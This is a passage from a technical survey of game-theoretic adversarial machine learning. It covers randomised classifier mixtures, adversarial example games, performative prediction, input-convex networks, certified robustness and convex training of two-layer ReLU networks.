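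The zero-sum two-ReLU game has no Nash equilibrium in single moves, but it has one when the adversary randomises. If the adversary tosses a fair coin to choose between $x=1$ and $x=-1$, the learner's expected cost is $\tfrac12$ for every $b$ between $-1$ and $1$ and higher outside that range. If the learner plays $b=0$, the adversary can't push the cost above $\tfrac12$. The coin toss and $b=0$ therefore form a Nash equilibrium. Only the adversary has to randomise here, because the learner's cost $|x-b|-\tfrac12x^2$ is convex in $b$. With a deep network, the learner may have to randomise too.

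### From every network to a few

If a network has a million weights and each can take ten values, it has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The distribution that the theorem allows would need a probability for each setting, which is far too many to store. Algorithms for finding mixed equilibria in continuous games don't necessarily help. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that several of them require unconstrained spaces or manifolds, whereas the attacker has to stay within its budget.

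The usual answer is to train a few networks and then optimise only the probabilities of using each one. This smaller problem is convex for any networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) show that, for a fixed list of classifiers and any closed, bounded set of perturbations, the error rate under attack is a convex, piecewise linear function of the probabilities. For a given image, each perturbation fools some subset of the classifiers, and the adversary picks a perturbation whose subset has the highest total probability. The expected error on that image is therefore a maximum of linear functions.

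Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for such a list. It repeatedly finds an attack on the current mixture and shifts probability away from the classifiers with high loss. If the loss is at most $M$, there are $K$ classifiers, and each attack is within $\delta$ of a best response on every classifier's loss, then after $T$ rounds the best mixture found is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt K}{\sqrt T}$$

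of the optimum. With four classifiers, a maximum loss of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04. The first term is the problem for networks, since finding the best attack is usually NP-hard. Mixing makes the learner's choice of probabilities convex, but the adversary still has to search a nonconvex score for each image.

Another version of the algorithm replaces that search with random samples of possible attacks and a smooth average that favours the worst ones. The average approximates the worst case more closely as the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ shrinks, but Meunier and colleagues' bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, which is already about 22,000 when $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The bound may be pessimistic, but it gives little assurance that sampling would be accurate for images with thousands of pixels.

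Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, with each network trained against attacks on the whole mixture. The mixtures were over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They say it is hard to draw precise conclusions because they could run each set-up only twice, and they kept the better run.

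A small list also limits what mixing can achieve. For two classifiers, let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their separate error rates under attack, and let $r$ be the share of inputs on which the adversary can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if $r>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, the best mixture uses each classifier half the time and has an error rate of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-r).$$

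Let $r$ be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but not both with the same perturbation. Choosing between the classifiers at random gives a lower error rate under attack than the better one alone only if $r$ is larger than the difference between their error rates. If both error rates are 50% and $r$ is 10%, choosing each classifier half the time reduces the error to 45%. A large $r$ is hard to achieve because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others. At best, mixing two classifiers halves the error rate of the better one.

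An optimal mixture of a short list of classifiers may also be worse than a single classifier that is not on the list. In Meunier and colleagues' opening example, half the examples are at 0 with label $-1$, a quarter are at $-1$ with label $+1$, and a quarter are at 1 with label $+1$. The adversary can move every example by 1. One classifier outputs $+1$ below $-\tfrac12$, and the other outputs $+1$ above $\tfrac12$. The adversary can make either of them wrong every time, but an even mixture of the two is wrong only 75% of the time, and a classifier that always outputs $-1$ is wrong only 50% of the time. The mixture is therefore part of an equilibrium when the learner has just the first two classifiers, but not when the learner can also choose the third.

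Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method called BARRE in response to the failure of earlier mixtures. It adds networks one at a time and takes these limits into account. They report that its mixtures match the robustness of strong single networks and of ensembles that average their members' outputs, with a fraction of the computation. A mixture runs only one network per image, whereas averaging requires running them all. This saving is a practical reason to randomise even if the mixture is far from an equilibrium over all possible networks.

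### An attack on classifiers the adversary has not seen

Randomising can also help an adversary that has to attack before it knows the classifier. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) train a generator, a network that takes an image, its label and some random noise and produces a perturbation. The adversary knows only the type of classifier it will face, so it trains the generator against a stand-in of that type while the stand-in learns to classify the altered images.

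Bose and colleagues prove that the order of play doesn't matter if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the measure of distance between images is convex, the generator can represent any measurable attack within the budget, and the set of classifiers is convex. The set of all measurable functions is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers with fixed features. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex set, but argue that such networks can approximate the equilibrium because large ones can approximate almost any function. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues doesn't require a convex set of classifiers, because the classifier can randomise too.

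In experiments on CIFAR-10, the generator fooled networks that had a known design but were trained on different images 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the best rival method. When Bose and colleagues trained the generator against VGG-16 and tested it on ResNet-18, a different design, ResNet-18's error rate was 96%, compared with 65% for the best rival. The generator raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 13% to 22%, but the rival methods raised it less.

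The theorem guarantees an attack that does as much damage as possible to the best defender in the class. The adversarially trained network is probably the closest to that defender among those Bose and colleagues tested, and the attack did relatively little damage to it. The high error rates of undefended networks show that the attack is practical, but they are weak evidence that training reached the equilibrium. Bose and colleagues describe the convergence of gradient methods in this game as an open question.

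### Attacker and defender language models

The same gap between distributions and weights appears if both players are language models, with one writing prompts to provoke harmful answers and the other trying to answer safely. Let the attacker write prompt $x$ with probability $q(x)$, let the defender give answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and let $r(x,y)$ score how harmful the exchange is. The expected score is

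$$\sum_x q(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

This is linear in $q$ and, separately, in $\pi$. If texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the zero-sum game has an equilibrium in distributions over text. The defender doesn't need to randomise, because it sees each prompt first and can choose the least harmful answer to it.

However, training adjusts weights, and the expected score is not generally convex in the weights. Suppose a single weight $a$ sets the probability of a safe answer to $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so if the model gives the safe answer once in 10,000 tries, the slope is about 0.0001 and a gradient step barely changes its behaviour. A real model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. A proof that an equilibrium exists over text therefore doesn't show that training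 two models against each other will find it.

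## Keeping convexity in the predictions or in the architecture

The usual training losses are convex in a network's outputs but generally not in its weights, as in the game between two language models. Some researchers therefore assume convexity only in the predictions. Others restrict the network's design so that its score is convex in the input, or replace its training problem with a convex one that has the same solution.

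### When deploying a model changes the data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Spammers who respond to a filter are a special case.

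A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. If the data come from best-responding followers, this model is the leader's move in a Stackelberg equilibrium. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would not change it. Together with the followers' responses, it forms a Nash equilibrium.

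Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable model has $\theta=0.25$ and an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model has $\theta=0.333$ and an error of 0.1833. Its predictions are slightly more extreme than the true probabilities, because a more confident prediction makes the coin more predictable.

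Their main theorem says when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Suppose the deployed parameters change by a distance $d$:

1. The data move by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average, where $\varepsilon$ measures how sensitive they are to the model.
2. This changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the loss.
3. If the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$ in every parameter direction (strong convexity), its minimiser moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$.

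Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this factor is 0.4. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the adversary with a linear loss has $\varepsilon=1/\rho$, so convergence is easier to guarantee when changing messages carries a large penalty.

Ordinary convexity does not guarantee that repeated retraining converges. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and deploying $\theta$ moves $y$ to $\varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ starts slightly above zero, retraining gives $-1$, then 1, then $-1$ again, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

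Strong convexity also keeps every stable model within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that without such assumptions, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. One can check whether a model is stable using only the data it induces, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model.

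### Strong convexity in the predictions

A network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, and distance between weights is a poor measure of how much a network has changed. The two-weight network computes the same function at $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$, so no spammer would respond differently to them. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the prediction function $f$ and measure distance by

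$$\|f-f'\|^2=\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-f'(x)\|^2,$$

averaged over the original data.

They require the loss to have a curvature of at least $\gamma$ in the prediction and a slope of at most $M$. If $p_f$ is the density of the data after deploying $f$, it must satisfy

$$\int\frac{(p_{f'}-p_f)^2}{p_f}\le\epsilon\,\|f-f'\|^2 .$$

The left side is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Finally, the squared distance between two predictors on the original data must be at most $C$ times their squared distance on any data that a model brings about.

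If the set of available predictors is convex, one round of retraining turns $f$ and $f'$ into new predictors $h$ and $h'$ with

$$\|h-h'\|\le\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}\,M}{\gamma}\,\|f-f'\|.$$

When the factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable predictor. The proof compares the slope of the loss at $h'$, in the direction from $h'$ to $h$, on two sets of data. On the data that $f'$ produces, $h'$ is optimal, so the slope can't be negative. On the data that $f$ produces, $h$ is optimal, so strong convexity makes the slope at most $-\gamma$ times the squared distance between $h$ and $h'$. The slopes differ only because the data differ, and the bounds on $M$ and the $\chi^2$ divergence limit how far apart the slopes can be. So if the data change little, $h$ and $h'$ must be close.

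The proof uses the straight line between two predictors, so the class of predictors must also contain their weighted averages. Networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this condition, as the example of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ showed. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore prove another version of the result for squared error. Suppose the networks can approximate the ideal predictor for each distribution to within $\kappa$, and let $f^*$ be the stable predictor among all measurable functions. If $2\sqrt{C\epsilon}M/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining approaches a neighbourhood of $f^*$ whose size is proportional to $\kappa$. A larger network can make $\kappa$ smaller.

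Squared error has constant curvature, but the logistic loss flattens out for confident predictions. If scores range from $-5$ to $5$, its curvature can be as low as 0.0066. The convex-class version of the theorem would then require an $\epsilon$ below about 0.00005, which means the data could hardly change in response to the model.

### How much the data may react

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on credit scoring. An applicant with features $x$ is rejected with probability $f(x)+\delta$, where $f(x)$ lies between 0 and $1-\delta$. Rejected applicants replace their easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of a randomly chosen person. The theorem for networks guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood when $\delta$ exceeds about 0.67. As expected, a network with six hidden units stabilised at $\delta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.9$, and so did networks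 with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units.

However, every applicant then has at least a two-thirds chance of rejection, whatever the model predicts. The model controls at most the remaining third, so the guarantee covers only data that react weakly to its predictions. The neighbourhood can also be large. With $\delta=0.9$, predictions lie between 0 and 0.1, and the theorem places the final predictor within about $5\kappa$ of $f^*$. If the approximation error $\kappa$ were 0.02, the bound would be as wide as the whole range of predictions. With $\delta=0.7$, the range is 0.3 and the bound is about $45\kappa$.

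A best-responding spammer generally violates the condition on the data. In the earlier example with a linear loss and $\rho=10$, the spammer changes a message's features to $(2.9,\,0.8)$. If the filter's second weight rises from 2 to 2.1, the spammer changes them to $(2.9,\,0.79)$. These points are only 0.01 apart, but they don't coincide, so the $\chi^2$ divergence is infinite.

Measuring how far the data move, as Perdomo and colleagues do, would allow such responses. But Mofakhami and colleagues show that retraining can then cycle, even when the loss is strongly convex in the prediction and the set of predictors is convex. In their counterexample, the model predicts $ax/\epsilon$ with $a$ between 1 and 3, the data move to the single point $x=\epsilon a$, and the best prediction is always 3.75. Retraining replaces $a$ by $3.75/a$, so a model that starts at $a=1.5$ alternates between 1.5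 and 2.5 forever.

The theorem also assumes that every round of retraining reaches a global minimum over the weights. In the experiments, Mofakhami and colleagues instead ran gradient descent until the loss changed by less than $10^{-9}$ between steps. The two-weight network would meet that criterion in its flat region, where it has learned nothing. Convexity in the predictions makes the target of training well behaved, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The theorem also doesn't show that the stable predictor is close to the learner's Stackelberg move.

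### Differentiating in function space

Convexity in the predictions can also help an adversary that leads. To plan its move, it needs to know how the retrained network will change, but the usual implicit gradient fails if the Hessian of the training loss has no inverse. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2024), in *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*, avoid this by treating the follower's move as a function $h$ instead of a list of weights:

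$$\min_\omega\;L_{\text{out}}(\omega,h^*_\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h^*_\omega=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}L_{\text{in}}(\omega,h).$$

Here $\omega$ is the leader's move, and $\mathcal H$ contains all square-integrable functions, whether or not a particular network can compute them. With squared error, $L_{\text{in}}$ is strongly convex in $h$, so the follower has exactly one best response.

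Suppose the adversary chooses the label $\omega$ of the two-weight network's only training example, at $x=1$. The network fits the label wherever $uv=\omega$. If the adversary raises the label from 1 to 1.1, the weights could move to many points on the new curve, but the output must rise by exactly 0.1. The follower's loss is $(h(1)-\omega)^2$, whose second derivative in the output is 2 and whose mixed derivative in the output and the label is $-2$. The implicit gradient formula gives $-(-2)/2=1$ for the derivative of the output with respect to the label, without inverting the singular Hessian in the weights.

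Their algorithm, FuncID, trains one network to approximate $h^*_\omega$ and another to approximate an "adjoint function", which is needed to compute the leader's gradient. If both players use the same data and the network has one output, the adjoint at each input is minus the slope of the leader's loss divided by the curvature of the follower's loss, each averaged over the possible labels. The algorithm needs second derivatives only with respect to the output, which uses less memory than differentiating twice with respect to the weights.

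Petrulionyte and colleagues prove that the leader approaches a stationary point, up to errors that depend on how well the two networks approximate their target functions. More steps by the leader don't remove these errors. Petrulionyte and colleagues cite convergence results for very large networks in support of good approximation, but acknowledge that the errors are still hard to quantify.

This theory requires the follower's training data to cover the inputs on which the leader evaluates the network. In the earlier retraining example, the only training input was $x=0$, so treating the network as a function does not determine the score of the spammer's message at $x=1$. The theory also assumes that the training inputs are fixed, so it applies directly to an adversary that changes labels or the importance of examples, but not to one that shifts inputs, as in Liu and Chawla's game.

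Petrulionyte and colleagues tested the method on estimating a causal effect from images when a hidden factor distorted the data, not on an adversarial game. With 5,000 training examples, it outperformed a leading specialised method, as well as implicit differentiation and unrolling in the weights. With 10,000 examples, it did about as well as the specialised method. These results suggest that the gradients are useful, but not that the follower's network reached a global optimum.

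### Networks that are convex in the input

A network can also make the adversary's problem convex. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, restrict the weights so that the output is a convex function of the input. With ReLUs, each hidden layer has the form

$$z_{i+1}=\mathrm{relu}(A_i z_i+C_i x+b_i),$$

where no entry of $A_i$ is negative after the first layer. The weights $C_i$, which pass the original input directly to later layers, can have either sign. Sums of convex functions with nonnegative weights are convex, and the ReLU keeps them convex because it is convex and never decreases. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) enforces the restriction by raising any disallowed weight to $10^{-8}$ after each training step.

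Changing both output weights of the two-ReLU network from $-1$ to 1 shows the effect. The score becomes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x-b)+\mathrm{relu}(b-x)=|x-b|,$$

so the filter treats messages as more suspicious the further they are from $b$. An adversary that starts at 0 minimises $|x-b|+\tfrac12x^2$. Its best response is $b$ if $b$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and otherwise the nearer end of that interval. This response is unique and moves by at most 0.01 when $b$ changes by 0.01.

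With the earlier illustrative cost $(b+\tfrac12)^2+x$, the learner's best move is now $b=-1$, where its cost is $-0.75$. The learner no longer has to deal with ties or jumps. Its cost is still not convex, because the slope drops from 4 to 3 at $b=1$. Gradient descent works here, but a convex follower does not guarantee that it will in general.

More generally, the adversary has a unique best response if its loss is convex and never falls as the score rises, and it faces a quadratic penalty for changes. The first-order conditions, with subgradients at the kinks, then characterize that response exactly. The adversary must want a low score, as a spammer does. Loan applicants want a high score, so a bank would need a concave score, which it could obtain by reversing the sign of an input-convex network's output.

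The learner's training problem is still nonconvex. For example, the two-weight network is convex in its input whenever its output weight is nonnegative, but its training loss is not convex.

### Fast certificates and their price

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use convexity to prove that small changes can't get a message past the filter. If $g(x)>0$ means spam and $g$ is convex, $g$ never falls below its tangent plane. A message therefore stays blocked under every change smaller than

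$$r(x)=\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that matches the chosen measure of distance. For $g(x)=x^2-1$ and a message at $x=3$, the certified distance is $8/6\approx1.33$. The actual distance to the boundary is 2, so the certificate is correct but conservative.

Computing a certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, this took 0.0018 seconds per image. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, took about 5.8 seconds, and a leading verification program took 9.1 seconds on a smaller network. Pfrommer and colleagues' certified distances were similar to or better than those of rival methods for total change across all pixels, and comparable but not consistently better for other measures. The certificates apply only to the class that the adversary wants to escape, such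 as spam.

The drawback is that the region of legitimate messages must be convex. A filter that accepts messages at $-2$ and 2 must also accept a spam message at 0. This matters less with many features, because an example is less likely to lie between others. Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set was a weighted average of the dog images, or the reverse, so some input-convex network can classify the whole training set correctly. Yet the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on that set. They leave closing this gap as an open problem.

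To improve accuracy, one version of the network takes two features for each pixel value $x$, $x-\mu$ and $|x-\mu|$, where $\mu$ is an average colour value. The certificate still works after an adjustment for how much these features can change, but the score may no longer be convex in the original image. If the second feature has a weight of $-1$, the network computes $-|x-\mu|$, which has the same kind of peak that made the adversary's response jump. This version therefore keeps the fast certificate but loses the guarantee of a unique best response.

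### Convex training problems for two-layer networks

If the learner follows, the important question is whether it can solve its training problem. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows that training a two-layer ReLU network with a squared weight penalty is exactly equivalent to a convex problem if the network is wide enough. The required width is at most one more than the number of training examples.

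The two-weight network shows the idea. With its single example at $x=1$ and target 1, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(v\,\mathrm{relu}(u)-1\big)^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^2+v^2).$$

Of all the weights that give the same output, those of equal size have the lowest penalty. For a positive output $p=uv$, the lowest possible penalty is therefore $\beta p$. To allow for neurons with negative output weights too, let $q$ be the size of their contribution. The problem becomes

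$$\min_{p,q\ge0}\;\tfrac12(p-q-1)^2+\beta(p+q),$$

which is convex. With $\beta=0.1$, the solution is $p=0.9$ and $q=0$, which corresponds to $u=v\approx0.95$.

With more examples, each neuron is active on some and inactive on others. Once this activation pattern is fixed, the neuron's output is linear in its input weights. The convex problem therefore has separate variables for every possible pattern, and constraints that keep each set of weights consistent with its pattern. If the data have $n$ examples and rank $r$ (usually the number of features), the number of patterns is at most

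$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

With 1,000 examples, there are 2,000 patterns for two features but about $5\times10^{21}$ for ten. Pilanci and Ergen note that no algorithm can avoid growth that is exponential in the number of features unless P = NP. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) reports convex problems that remain polynomial in all parameters for certain two- and three-layer convolutional networks. Small convolutional filters help because each covers only a few pixels.

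An adversary that leads could use this convex problem to compute the learner's loss after retraining, but it may not know which network the learner will choose, because the optimal weights need not be unique. With squared error, all solutions agree on the training examples, but the theorem does not guarantee that they agree on new messages. The possible activation patterns also change when the adversary moves the training inputs, so it can't solve one fixed convex problem for every attack.

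Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, reduce the computation by sampling activation patterns. By their bound, sampling about 20,000 patterns for 1,000 examples gives 90% confidence that another random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. This does not bound the distance to the exact optimum. In their experiments, far fewer patterns than examples could still give good classifiers.

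They also formulate adversarial training as a convex problem for networks with one hidden layer. An attack can change which neurons an input activates. A smaller attack budget leaves less room for this, and the gap between the convex problem and the original one shrinks to zero as the budget does. The convex problem therefore approximates the game best when attacks are small.

### Very wide networks

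Width can make a network almost linear in its weights. Suppose a network has $m$ hidden neurons and a single training example at $x=1$:

$$f(1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\mathrm{relu}(u_j).$$

If every $u_j$ starts at 1, half the $v_j$ at 1 and the other half at $-1$, the output is 0. To raise it to 1, each weight needs to change by only $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is 0.005 with 10,000 neurons. The products of these changes can alter the output by at most 0.0025, so nearly all of the increase comes from the linear part. With four neurons, each weight has to change by 0.25, and the products can contribute up to 0.125.

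As long as the weights of a very wide network stay close to their starting values, a loss that is convex in the predictions is almost convex in the weights, and so is the worst-case loss. Convergence results for adversarial training of such networks rely on this. But the adversary's search can be just as hard as before, so a small loss against the attacks used in training does not guarantee a small loss against the best ones.

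The widths can be large even without an adversary. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi cite a result that a network with one hidden layer has no bad valleys in its training loss if it has at least $2n+2$ hidden neurons for $n$ examples. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the minimum is 100,002 neurons, which gives the first layer about 307 million weights. Even at that width, they list no general result showing that ordinary gradient training converges.

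Pilanci and Ergen point out that in analyses of very wide networks, almost no hidden neurons change enough to learn useful features, so the network behaves much like a linear classifier on features fixed by its random starting weights. They cite experiments in which this linear approximation could not fully explain how well ordinary networks perform.
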